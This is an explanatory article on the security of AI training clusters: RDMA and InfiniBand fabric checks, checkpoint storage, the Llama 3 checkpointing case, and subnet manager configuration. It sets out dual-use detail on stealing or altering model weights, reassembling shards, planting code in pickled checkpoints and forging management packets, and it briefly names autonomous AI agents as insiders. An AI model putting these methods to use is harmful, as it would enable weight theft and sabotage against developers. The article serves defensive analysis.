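# Security of cluster interconnects and checkpoint storage in AI training

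## How a training cluster moves and stores its data

A training cluster is a large group of servers, called nodes, that work together to train one AI model. Each node holds several accelerators (the chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic), and a very fast network connects the nodes so that the cluster behaves in many ways like a single machine. Engineers call the links, switches and adapters of this network the fabric. During training, software repeatedly saves the state of the model to storage, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, pass through both the fabric and checkpoint storage. The security of both depends on who can read, change or delay that data.

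Most of the technology that training clusters use to move and store data comes from supercomputing, where one organisation usually owned every machine and wanted speed above all. One example is InfiniBand, a dedicated network technology that many AI clusters use. Lee and Kim (2007) noted in *A Comprehensive Framework for Enhancing Security in InfiniBand Architecture* that its specification had left out security aspects. AI clusters have inherited this design. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) conclude in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the US standards institute NIST, that AI data centres still lack established security standards and guidelines of their own.

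### One training step

At each step of training, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the real text, and computes gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would have improved the prediction. No single accelerator can hold a large model or process the data in a reasonable time, so software divides the work among many accelerators. Several copies of the model process different parts of the batch. Within each copy, some accelerators hold the early layers and others hold the later ones, and software may also split a single layer across several accelerators.

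Each of these divisions produces traffic, and *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much. Activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, take up B × T × d × s bytes, where B is the number of text sequences in the batch, T their length in tokens, d the width of the model's internal vectors and s the number of bytes per value. With 8 sequences of 8,192 tokens, a width of 8,192 and two bytes per value, this is about 1.1 gigabytes each time. Gradients take up P × s bytes for a model with P parameters, so a model with 70 billion parameters and two-byte gradients produces 140 gigabytes of gradients per copy of the model at every step.

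The copies of the model have to apply the same update, so they combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which adds up the values from every accelerator and gives each one the sum. Clusters often add within each rack first and then between racks. Two networks carry this traffic. The scale-up network connects accelerators in one rack or pod, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's link technology (UALink is an open standard for the same job). The scale-out network connects nodes and racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

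Their speeds differ a good deal. In preliminary specifications, NVIDIA lists 3,600 gigabytes per second per accelerator for sixth-generation NVLink, twice the fifth generation's figure, and 260 terabytes per second for a whole rack of 72 accelerators. NVLink figures add up both directions, as Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* states for the fifth generation. For the scale-out side of the same rack, WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 1.6 terabits per second of adapter bandwidth per accelerator, which is 200 gigabytes per second. If that figure is for one direction, as is usual for network adapters, the links inside the rack are about nine times as fast as those that leave it. A single 1.6-terabit connection would still need only 0.7 seconds to send the 140 gigabytes above. Any security check on this path has to run in hardware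 at that speed, or very expensive accelerators will sit idle.

Besides gradients, accelerators exchange model parameters, optimizer states and activations, according to Avesani and colleagues. A tap on the right links could therefore in principle yield the weights, but the eavesdropper would have to collect the pieces from many places and put them in order, which is much more work than copying a checkpoint. Some InfiniBand switches also do part of the gradient summing, through a feature that NVIDIA calls SHARP. These switches must be able to read the gradients they sum, which limits the use of end-to-end encryption.

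### One save

According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. A single failed node can halt a run that has been going for weeks, and checkpoints let training resume from the last good state. A checkpoint usually includes the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight), so it can be several times as large as the weights alone.

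A typical save passes through up to three tiers of storage, depending on the cluster. Each node first copies its share of the model out of accelerator memory, often to its own solid-state drives, because this is fastest and lets training continue. The data then goes to a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. Copies the developer wants to keep or share go to an object store, which holds data as named objects and offers little beyond two operations, PUT to store an object and GET to fetch it. Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage as the backbone of AI data centres, mostly because it is cheap and can grow to enormous sizes.

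The number of people and machines that can reach the data tends to grow as the data moves outward from a node's local drive. On that drive, the node's operating system decides who may read a file, and an outsider needs either an account on the node or possession of the drive. A parallel file system's servers must decide which of thousands of client machines to trust to identify the user making a request. An object store usually accepts a valid token or signed request from any machine that can reach it. A checkpoint is also most likely to be stored complete and in one place in the outer tiers.

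Storage traffic may also share a transport mechanism with training traffic. NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol for accessing another machine's solid-state drives, can run over RDMA, the same mechanism that carries the gradients.

### RDMA, step by step

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network adapter read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. It is the normal way to move data on InfiniBand. RDMA over Converged Ethernet, or RoCE, carries the InfiniBand transport over Ethernet equipment, and its second version puts the packets inside ordinary UDP/IP packets, the format of much internet traffic. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025), in *RoCE BALBOA*, cite a figure of up to 70% for RDMA's share of cloud network traffic. A transfer goes like this:

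1. The receiving program registers a region of its memory with the adapter. The operating system pins the region, so that it stays at the same physical location, and the adapter gets a pair of keys for it. The local key is for programs on the same machine. The remote key, or R_Key, is a 32-bit number that another machine must present to read or write the region.
2. Each program creates a queue pair, the send queue and receive queue that form one end of a connection. The programs then exchange the numbers of their queue pairs, the memory address and the R_Key. The usual software library for this sends them over an unencrypted TCP channel, according to Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, though an application can arrange its own exchange over HTTPS.
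3. Each program connects its queue pair to the other one: it enters the other machine's network address, the number of the queue pair there, and the starting values of the counters for packets in each direction.
4. The sending program places a write request in its send queue. Its adapter fetches the data, divides it into packets and transmits them. The adapter at the other end checks the packets and copies their contents straight into the registered memory.

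The first three steps happen once per connection, and the fourth can be repeated any number of times. In an ordinary remote write, the receiving processor does nothing, and the receiving program is not notified that new data has arrived. In a send, by contrast, the receiving program prepares a buffer in advance, and its adapter notifies it when a message has filled the buffer.

### The checks that TCP and TLS provide

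By contrast, the operating system handles every packet of a connection over TCP, the internet's standard transport protocol. It keeps the connections of different programs apart and doesn't let ordinary users write raw packets, as *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) points out. TLS, which browsers use on top of TCP for HTTPS, adds cryptography. The server proves its identity with a certificate, both sides derive secret keys, and every record of data is encrypted and carries a tag that only a holder of the key can compute. Record numbers let the receiver reject an old record that someone has captured and sent again. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adapts the same methods to newer data-centre protocols, partly to protect against eavesdroppers inside the network infrastructure.

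RDMA has almost none of this. It does not use certificates to verify who is at the other end, and it sends headers and contents in plaintext. Programs access the network adapter directly, bypassing the operating system's usual layers, so the operating system no longer enforces its policy on their traffic (*CoRD*, 2025). Remote reads and writes also bypass the software on the receiving machine, which therefore cannot log them. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists these unauditable accesses among the main obstacles to building secure storage on RDMA. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* notes that RoCE packets do not appear in a server's standard Ethernet counters, so administrators have to check a separate set.

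The comparison slightly favors TCP, which also sends plaintext unless TLS is added. An application can likewise encrypt its data before handing it to RDMA, but the encryption takes processor or accelerator time, which reduces the speed that people chose RDMA for, and a forged write would still overwrite memory. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still describes RDMA as having no built-in encryption. Newer designs specify stronger protection. For example, the transport in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) has a security layer that encrypts contents and transport headers and authenticates network addresses.

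### What the receiving adapter checks

RDMA packets do not go unchecked. The adapter examines the following fields when a remote write comes in.

| Field | Length | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | 32 bits each in IPv4, 16 bits each within an InfiniBand subnet | Do they belong to an open connection? |
| Operation code | 8 bits | Does this connection allow the operation? |
| Partition key (P_Key) | 16 bits | Is the sender in a group that may talk to this port? |
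| Destination queue pair number | 24 bits | Does this queue pair exist, with this sender's address? |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | Is this the next packet? |
| Memory address | 64 bits | Does it lie inside the registered region? |
| Remote key (R_Key) | 32 bits | Does it fit the region, and may the sender write there? |
| Length of the transfer | 32 bits | Does the data fit? |
| End-to-end checksum (ICRC) | 32 bits | Did the contents change by accident on the way? |
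| Link checksum | 32 bits on Ethernet, 16 bits on InfiniBand | Did the last link damage the packet? |

The layout is old, and Shanley's *InfiniBand Network Architecture* (2002) already describes the 24-bit sequence number. The file *rte_ib.h* in DPDK, a widely used packet-processing library, defines the 8-bit operation code and the 16-bit partition key from a later edition of the specification. According to Taranov and colleagues, checksums are verified first, then the address and queue pair number together, then the sequence number, and finally the memory key and permissions. Only the first packet of a long write carries the memory address, R_Key and length, so later packets rely on the connection and the sequence number.

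The table omits the number of the *sending* queue pair because a remote write packet does not carry it. The designers regarded a connection as a private channel between two points, so the receiver stores the sender's number once, during set-up, and assumes it for every later packet. The receiving adapter therefore cannot distinguish between two programs on the same machine if both address the same destination.

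These checks are good at catching accidental errors. A checksum reveals bits that noise has flipped, the sequence number exposes lost and duplicate packets, and the R_Key stops a faulty program from overwriting memory it has no permission to use. A random 24-bit number matches the expected one only once in 16.8 million tries, but an attacker can choose the values. The checksum formula is public and uses no secret, so anyone who alters a packet can compute a matching checksum. The R_Key crosses the network in plaintext, so anyone who sees it can reuse it. According to NVIDIA's security guide, InfiniBand keys serve as access tokens and take no part in cryptographic operations. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2020) calls the protection weak against anyone positioned inside the network, and *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov et al., 2021) demonstrates attacks on it.

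NVIDIA's guide makes a reasonable case that existing controls offer some protection. The R_Key check runs in the adapter's hardware, and an attacker with full control of the host cannot switch it off. A protection domain ties each R_Key to a particular set of queue pairs, and a central manager assigns partition membership. These controls limit what a compromised host can do with keys it does not have, but they don't protect against the use of a key that the attacker has copied or guessed.

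### Authenticated encryption and side channels

Authenticated encryption closes most of this gap. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it, together with a number that must never repeat under the same key (the nonce), to encrypt the data and compute a tag over the result. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the two differ. Unlike a checksum, a valid tag can't practically be computed without the key. AES-GCM, the usual form in network hardware, normally has 128-bit tags. For RDMA, Taranov (2021) outlines a scheme that encrypts the contents but leaves the headers readable so that switches can forward the packet. The tag also covers the headers, so the receiver can detect any change to them. A tag does not by itself stop someone from replaying a genuine packet, so the receiver must also keep track of which nonces it has already accepted.

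Encryption leaves side channels open, so information can still escape through timing or competition for shared hardware without anyone reading the data. Xing and colleagues give an example from RDMA adapters, which keep recently used memory-management data in a small cache on the card. When an entry is missing, the adapter has to fetch it from the server's main memory, which causes a measurable delay. An attacker who uses the same adapter can fill the cache, wait, and then time their own requests to learn which parts of memory another user has accessed. This reveals a pattern of activity, but recovering a model's weights from it would be much harder.

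### Who the attackers are

The harm can take three forms. Theft means copying weights, training data or other secrets. Alteration means changing them, for instance to damage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Alteration may be the hardest to notice, since Guo and Tomlinson report that defective chips already produce wrong results in AI data centres without raising any alarm. Disruption means slowing or stopping the run. An attacker's options depend mostly on where he starts, and a capable attacker will use access to one part of the cluster to reach others.

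- **An ordinary user on a node** has an account, or a job running there, but no administrator rights. A stolen password or a malicious software package can put an outsider in the same place. The user shares a network adapter with the victim, which Taranov and colleagues consider common in private clusters. Encryption between the two machines may not help, because the attacker's packets go through the same encrypted link as everyone else's. Such a user may want to steal or alter data that belongs to other users, or to disrupt their work by using up the adapter's resources.
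- **An administrator of one node** can forge packets from scratch and give the machine a false network address. A customer who rents a whole server is in this position from the start, and so is an intruder who has broken out of a virtual machine. Encrypted links between other nodes stop the forgeries. They do not protect whatever this node may legitimately read, which can include its share of the model and a file system full of checkpoints. The likely aim is theft or alteration of data elsewhere in the cluster, though forged packets can also break connections.
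- **A compromised switch or a tapped cable** sits between the end points. A passive tap serves theft only. A switch can also alter, delay or drop packets. Views differ on whether to plan for this: Xing and colleagues assume a trustworthy network and leave the case out, while Rothenberger and colleagues include attackers inside the network. Guo and Tomlinson worry about it most where a training run spans several data centres and traffic leaves the building. Authenticated encryption deals with theft and alteration here, but no encryption can force a switch to deliver a packet.
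- **A holder of management credentials** has the passwords or keys with which operators configure the fabric and the storage, such as the management keys of an InfiniBand network. This attacker does not have to defeat the packet checks, because he can change the settings behind them. All three harms are open to him, disruption most easily. He may be an employee, and Guo and Tomlinson add that autonomous AI agents with access to the systems are now insiders as well.
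- **A person with physical access to hardware** may be a technician, a courier or a burglar. Drives are the obvious target for theft, and a tap on a cable is another. Alteration usually takes the form of an implant in firmware, the low-level software inside adapters, drives and management controllers. Guo and Tomlinson note that firmware survives a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk, so a few minutes at the rack can matter long after the visitor has gone. Disruption takes no skill at all, only a hand on the right cable.

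## Llama 3: how a training run multiplies copies of a model

Meta released Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 and described its training run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The run used up to 16,384 GPUs, and some clusters are now several times that size. Meta also published the finished weights, so nobody needed to steal them. The run is still a useful historical case because Meta gave unusually full figures on how often training failed and how it stored the checkpoints, and because developers who keep their weights secret train in much the same way.

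### Why the job had to save so often

Over 54 days of pre-training, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or for changes to the configuration or data, and the other 419 were unexpected. It put about 78% of the unexpected ones down to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. On average one came every 3.1 hours. (The figure of 2.78 hours that later papers quote also counts the planned stops.)

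Because the GPUs train in lockstep, one failure can send all of them back to the last checkpoint. A failure can come at any moment between two saves, so on average it wastes half the interval. With hourly saves, 419 failures would have wasted about 210 hours, or 16% of the 54 days. But Meta reports that more than 90% of the time went to useful training. Unless Meta left repeated work out of that figure, it must have saved more than once an hour. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, suggests about 20 saves between expected failures, or one every 9.3 minutes for a cluster of this size.

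The checkpoints went to Tectonic, Meta's distributed file system, which gave the run 240 petabytes of storage on 7,500 servers with solid-state drives. Tectonic could sustain 2 terabytes per second and peak at 7. Each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes, and because they all saved at once, they briefly saturated the storage network.

Storage built for such bursts can usually deliver data about as fast as it takes it in, which helps a restarting job load a checkpoint but would also help a thief copy one. At Argonne National Laboratory, part of an object store called DAOS wrote at nearly 1 terabyte per second and read at 600 gigabytes per second, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. The system could save a full Llama 3 405B checkpoint in under ten seconds. Reading the weights alone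 at 600 gigabytes per second would take about 1.4 seconds.

### What one checkpoint contains

Training software usually stores the working weights at 2 bytes each, so 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes. It also keeps a master copy at 4 bytes each, because many updates are too small to register at the lower precision. Adam, the most common optimizer, adds two 4-byte running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter.

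| | Weights only | Full checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per parameter | 2 | 14 |
| Size for 405 billion parameters | 810 GB | 5.7 TB |
| Time over one 400 Gbit/s link | 16 seconds | 1 minute 53 seconds |
| 1,296 hourly copies | 1.05 PB | 7.3 PB |

The last row assumes, for illustration, that a developer saves to shared storage every hour and deletes nothing for 54 days. Meta may not have done this, but the copies would have filled only 3% of Tectonic's 240 petabytes, so lack of space would not have forced Meta to delete any.

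The estimate of 5.7 terabytes is close to the 5.29 that MLCommons uses for the same model. Figures for larger models vary more. For a model with one trillion parameters, MLCommons gives 15 terabytes, of which 13.2 are optimizer state. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), an organisation that supports the Lustre file system, give 18 terabytes.

A checkpoint also has smaller parts that matter to a thief. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance uses to save and load its models. Besides weights and optimizer state, the system stores the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the random number generator's state, and each worker's position in the training data. The data-loader files include the paths of the source datasets, their sampling proportions, and a buffer of text waiting for the next batch. Whoever copies the whole checkpoint therefore also learns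 the data mixture, which many developers guard closely.

### What changed at 100,000 GPUs

Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that a single H100 GPU fails once every 50,000 hours, which means one failure every three hours with 16,384 GPUs and one every three minutes with a million. If every failure sends the whole job back to a checkpoint, checkpoints must also be saved more often. MLCommons calculates one every 1.5 minutes for 100,000 accelerators. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), from the storage industry association SNIA, gives 2,000 to 2,500 a day. Even at the lower MLCommons rate, checkpointing a trillion-parameter model would mean writing more than 14 petabytes a day.

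Recent accounts from developers show a different pattern, in which the frequent copies stay near the GPUs and only a few reach shared storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which saves the model at every training step. It keeps each GPU's share of the model in the main memory of that GPU's server and a second copy on another server, with local solid-state drives as a further tier. The scheduler picks backup servers outside the group of machines that it would remove together after a fault. Saving this way slows training by less than 0.9%. ByteRobust avoids remote storage for recovery because the network to it is slow and a storage failure could hang the job. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the time was productive.

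The backup copies cross the cluster's network in small chunks, in the gaps between other training traffic. So the saved state itself crosses the network at every step, though it is still scattered over many links.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes on Meta's clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, which span several buildings. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. In the paper's new design, 10 to 20 groups of GPUs each hold a complete copy of the model and optimizer, and a failure stops only one group. That group fetches the current state from healthy groups while they keep training, which raises effective training time to 80%. The healthy GPU writes its state to main memory, and the recovering GPU fetches it over HTTP. Plain HTTP does not encrypt data or authenticate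 the requester, so the security of this transfer depends on the TLS or network isolation the operator adds.

Meta's system still writes to persistent storage every 100 steps in case the whole cluster has to reboot. At about 20 seconds a step, that is one save every 33 minutes, far less often than the models predicted.

Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs by customers of his employer, the storage company VAST Data. In one run of an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes. Lockwood infers that developers save more often to local drives, which his systems do not track. He concludes that customers need less storage bandwidth than many assume, a finding that is more credible because it does not obviously help his employer sell storage. The average run in his data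 wrote about 2,100 checkpoints to shared storage, though customers may not have kept them all. The assumption that 1,300 were written for Llama 3 is therefore not excessive.

### Where the copies go

The following table traces a large model's weights from the GPUs outward. Details differ between developers.

| Place | Who can read the copy | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The training job and the node's administrators | When the job ends, if the operator clears the memory |
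| Main memory of the same or a neighbouring node | The same people on either node, and any machine that the recovery service answers | When a later save overwrites it |
| Local drives | Accounts with permission on the node, its administrators, and anyone who removes a drive | When newer saves replace it, though traces can remain on the drive |
| Parallel file system | Users with the right file permissions, storage administrators, and any client machine that can pass for a trusted one | When a retention rule or a person deletes it |
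| Object store | Storage administrators and anyone with valid credentials | When an expiry rule or a person deletes it |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning jobs | The people and services that run those jobs | When someone cleans up after the job |
| Backups and archives | Backup administrators, and the supplier if the copies are off site | Often only after months or years |

Some systems do not clear GPU memory automatically. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a later tenant on shared hardware may find remnants of sensitive data in that memory.

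Research use may account for the largest number of checkpoint readers. Over six months, ByteDance's platform recorded 34,794 cases of software loading a checkpoint into a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it. Of these, 19,844 were for evaluation, 13,080 were for moving between training stages, such as from pre-training to fine-tuning, and only 1,870 were for resuming an interrupted pre-training run. The count covers image and video models as well as text models, and it understates recovery because it omits restarts on an unchanged arrangement. Even so, a developer who restricted checkpoints to the training job would break most of these other uses.

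Each such job can also leave its own copies. ByteCheckpoint's loader first downloads files into a shared-memory directory on the node, where other programs may be able to read them if the permissions are loose. ByteDance's earlier practice was worse, because a separate script downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new one. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the data during loading, which avoids the extra stored copy, although its designers did this for speed.

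Checkpoints are often deleted late or not at all. Slides from Future of Memory and Storage, an industry conference, divide them by purpose. Software overwrites the latest checkpoints often, keeps those with the best test scores for longer, and keeps milestones saved by hand for longest. ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files so that researchers can trace problems back. Evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it is saved, and then hardly anyone uses it. After a set time, the system moves the files from solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks but keeps their original paths, so researchers can still find them easily, as can an intruder with an old list of files.

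Even real deletion may not erase the data immediately. A solid-state drive cannot overwrite a small area in place, so it writes new data elsewhere and marks the old data as invalid. The old data stays in the memory chips until the drive erases the whole block that contains it. Software on the server can't normally read it, but someone with the drive and the right equipment may be able to, unless the operator has encrypted the drive or wiped it properly.

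### What a thief needs

To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights and enough knowledge of the architecture to use them. Leaving out the optimizer state cuts the amount to copy by six sevenths, and ByteCheckpoint makes this easy because it writes model and optimizer state to separate files. However, the optimizer state includes the master copy of the weights, so restricting access to the model files alone would do little to protect the weights. A thief who can tolerate some loss of quality can also compress the weights to 4 bits each before sending them out. Llama 3 405B would then be about 200 gigabytes, which would take 4 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit link.

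Sharding, the division of a model among many GPUs, incidentally hinders theft from a single machine. For most of its pre-training, Llama 3 405B ran with each layer split eight ways and the layers divided among 16 groups, so 128 GPUs together held one full copy of the working weights. The eight GPUs in a server held about one sixteenth of that copy, or some 50 gigabytes. To assemble the model from memory, an intruder would need to control 16 servers that together held every layer, and the cluster contained 128 such sets of servers.

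Sharding offers much less protection in storage. For a 405-billion-parameter model that ByteDance trained on 8,960 GPUs, ByteCheckpoint would write three files per GPU, or about 27,000 in total. But it also writes one global metadata file, which lists every piece of every tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weight matrix of a layer) with its name, its position in the tensor and its location in the stored files. The loader uses this list to reassemble the model automatically in any arrangement. A thief who copies the metadata file with the shards can do the same, and one who can run the developer's loading software doesn't have to understand the format. A thief who has only the shards has to work out how they fit together, but file sizes and the regular structure of language models offer plenty of clues.

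Evaluation jobs undo much of the sharding because they load the model onto fewer servers. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 weights fit into the GPU memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, so an intruder who can read the memory of those two servers can copy all the weights.

A checkpoint's value to a thief depends on when it was saved. Meta trained Llama 3 405B for about 1.2 million steps, then extended the length of text it could handle, and finished with a short annealing phase that lowered the learning rate further. By the end of the long first stage, Meta had already spent most of the money it would spend on computing. A checkpoint from that point would also lack the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which some thieves would regard as an advantage. A checkpoint from the first week is worth far less, because the thief would need a comparable cluster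 and good data to profit from it. He would also want the optimizer state, since training resumes badly without it. Such an early checkpoint may be most valuable for what it reveals about the architecture and the data mixture.

The usefulness of a partial copy is harder to judge. Language models can often lose a few middle layers and still work tolerably after some further training, so a thief with 15 of 16 groups of layers might be able to repair the gap. A copy that lacks one eighth of every matrix would be much harder to repair. Late in training, weights change little from one checkpoint to the next, so a thief might also be able to combine shards from neighbouring checkpoints into a usable copy. Developers should not assume that an interrupted theft has failed.

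Someone can learn about a model from the size of its checkpoints without opening them. Lockwood grouped checkpoints by size and estimated how many parameters each customer's model had, with an error of about 15%. Encryption would not have stopped him, because it barely changes the size of the data.

### Altered checkpoints and unsafe files

Anyone who can write to a checkpoint can change the model without access to the GPUs. The change takes effect the next time a restart, fine-tuning job or deployment loads the file. Continued training may undo a change to an early checkpoint, but a change to the final one has no such correction.

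Accidental damage gives some idea of how hard small changes are to find. In a training job on 32,000 GPUs, Meta counted 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption, and traced them to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. An attacker would choose much smaller values and avoid any visible effect on training.

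After ByteDance engineers change the training code, they sometimes go back several steps and confirm that the loss (the measure of prediction error) repeats down to the last bit. ByteDance introduced this check for another reason, but it could also reveal altered weights, which would almost certainly produce a different loss. The check works only if the hardware arrangement and calculations are unchanged, and it cannot protect a copy that somebody alters afterwards.

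The file format can be a more direct danger. Python usually saves objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the object, and it can call almost any Python function. An attacker who plants malicious instructions in a pickled checkpoint can therefore run commands on every machine that loads it, with all the privileges of the training job. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, relies on pickle in its ordinary save function, and MLCommons uses that function in a benchmark meant to resemble real systems. Guo and Tomlinson report a significant rise in incidents involving malicious models on public sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

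Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only tensors and a short list of simple types. Programmers can switch the restriction off, and researchers found a flaw in earlier versions that let code run even with it on. The safetensors format, developed by Hugging Face, is safer because it contains no executable instructions. A file starts with the length of its header, then the header, which lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position, and then the raw numbers. The format can't store most of the other objects in a training checkpoint, so developers need a second format for those, and if they use pickle, loading the checkpoint could again run malicious code. Safetensors also does not prevent anyone from changing the numbers.

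Detecting such changes takes cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. This helps only if the attacker can't replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature prevents that, because making one requires a private key that the storage system doesn't hold. For a sharded checkpoint, the developer can list the hashes of all the files, together with the run and step number, and sign the list. The loader then rejects a changed shard or a genuine one from the wrong step. Hashing takes little time. In ByteDance's run on 8,960 GPUs, each GPU's share of a full checkpoint would come to about 630 megabytes, which a single modern processor core can hash in about a second while training continues. But a signature proves only who signed the data, so a compromised training node can still sign a poisoned model.

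### Fewer copies, and what they cost

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoint integrity or access. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. In practice, operators can limit the number of copies, track and encrypt them, and make them slow to remove.

If a developer kept only the latest two checkpoints, the best one and one milestone a day, the 54 days of the Llama 3 example would leave 57 copies instead of 1,296. This would reduce storage more than risk, because a thief needs only one good copy. If all the copies sit in the same directory under the same permissions, deleting 95% of them barely makes theft harder. Reducing the number of places that hold copies lowers the risk more, for example by clearing evaluation servers after each job and forbidding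 private copies. Developers can also save checkpoints less often if they can repair a failed step directly. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving nodes recompute only the lost part of a step. Developers would still need a durable copy to recover from a power failure across the whole cluster.

A security team needs an inventory of copies to delete them reliably. ByteDance has about 190 rearranged loads a day, too many for anyone to maintain the list by hand. ByteCheckpoint already sends the file path, step and GPU number of its saving and loading operations to a remote database for performance analysis, and a security team could build on such records. The resulting inventory would still miss copies made with an ordinary file command and drives sent out for repair.

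Encrypting the files and keeping the keys separate protects against people who can reach only the files, including storage administrators and anyone who finds an old drive. If each run has its own key, the developer can also destroy that key to make every encrypted copy from the run unreadable, even copies the inventory missed. Encryption doesn't stop someone who controls a job with legitimate access from getting the decrypted weights. The developer must also avoid losing the key, which would mean losing the run, and have it available at every restart, because thousands of GPUs sit idle until it arrives.

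A limit on outgoing traffic means the model's size helps protect it from theft. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits for some high-security data centres. Copying out the 810 gigabytes of weights would take 1.8 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but seven and a half days at 10 megabits per second, long enough for someone to notice. The limit also slows legitimate transfers to other sites, so operators would need an exception for those, which attackers could then target.

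Fault tolerance conflicts with several of these measures. ByteRobust puts copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together, and Meta spreads complete replicas over several buildings, whereas a security team would prefer few locations and few people with access. Researchers also want old checkpoints so they can compare versions, investigate a sudden rise in the loss, or average several late checkpoints into a better model. Some old checkpoints are needed for security too. If a developer discovers in the sixth week that someone altered the model in the third, only a checkpoint from before the change can save the run, and it may already have been deleted under a strict retention rule. Keeping a few signed milestones on separate storage, under their own keys and where the training job cannot overwrite them, would cover that case but add a few more copies to guard.

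## The InfiniBand subnet manager: who may configure the network

On an InfiniBand network, a program called the subnet manager decides which machines may communicate and which route their traffic takes, including training traffic and checkpoints. It runs on a server or a switch and can reconfigure every port in its subnet, the part of the network it manages. An intruder who takes over or successfully impersonates the subnet manager can reconfigure those ports without breaking into any other machine.

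### From power-on to a working network

A newly powered InfiniBand network can't carry ordinary traffic, because its ports have no addresses and its switches have no routes. Every adapter and switch contains a small management agent, and the subnet manager configures the network by sending packets to these agents. The packets always go to queue pair 0 and travel in a lane of the link reserved for them. *A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks* (Schmitt, 2019) explains that they can also list the port through which each switch should forward them. The manager needs this at the start, when the switches have no forwarding tables.

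The manager first maps the subnet by querying one device after another. Each device reports its type (adapter or switch) and a 64-bit identifier called a GUID, which it keeps in flash memory. The manager then assigns 16-bit local addresses, calculates the paths between them, and loads a forwarding table into every switch. It also writes to each port a list of the partitions that port belongs to. It then sweeps the network at intervals and adjusts the configuration when a node restarts or a link fails.

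Operators often run several managers, but only one can be master. The others stand by to take over if it stops responding. *Security in InfiniBand*, an NVIDIA paper, says that the manager with the highest priority setting becomes master, and a tie goes to the one with the lower GUID. The priority is only a configured number (from 0 to 15 on the switches Schmitt examined), so it does not prove that a candidate is legitimate. Schmitt also found a command in the switch software of Mellanox, which NVIDIA later bought, that ignores the election rules and tries to manage the fabric.

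### What a forged management packet could change

An unprotected port acts on any valid management packet, no matter who sent it. The sender could switch the port off, change its address, or rewrite a switch's forwarding table so that packets take a different path or never arrive. The sender could also add their own machine to a partition the operator had excluded it from. The subnet manager also sets where devices send error reports, so a rogue manager could divert those reports to itself.

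Disruption is the most immediate danger because one failure can halt a whole training run. An attacker who disabled a different port every few minutes could stop the run from making progress, and for a while this might look like ordinary hardware failures.

Stealing weights takes more steps, because management packets don't contain them and a machine that joins a new partition still needs a valid R_Key, or a way to forge data packets, before it can read another machine's memory. But joining the partition does let the machine reach storage servers, and an attacker who changes a route can send traffic through a switch they already control.

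### Los Alamos, 2014: a device file open to all users

*L M N O P Keys* (Coulter, 2014) describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory had to let ordinary users send management packets in order to run one piece of software, Fabric Collective Accelerator. The software speeds up joint operations such as all-reduce by sending data to groups of machines at once. To set up these groups, a user's program had to send requests to the subnet administrator, a service that runs alongside the subnet manager. Linux had no dedicated interface for these requests, so programs had to use a general device file for management packets. The system could not separate group requests from other management packets, or reads from writes, so the laboratory had to make the file readable and writable by everyone.

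With that access, any user could flood the network with management packets, disable ports (including the manager's own), or start a rogue manager. Coulter does not mention any actual misuse.

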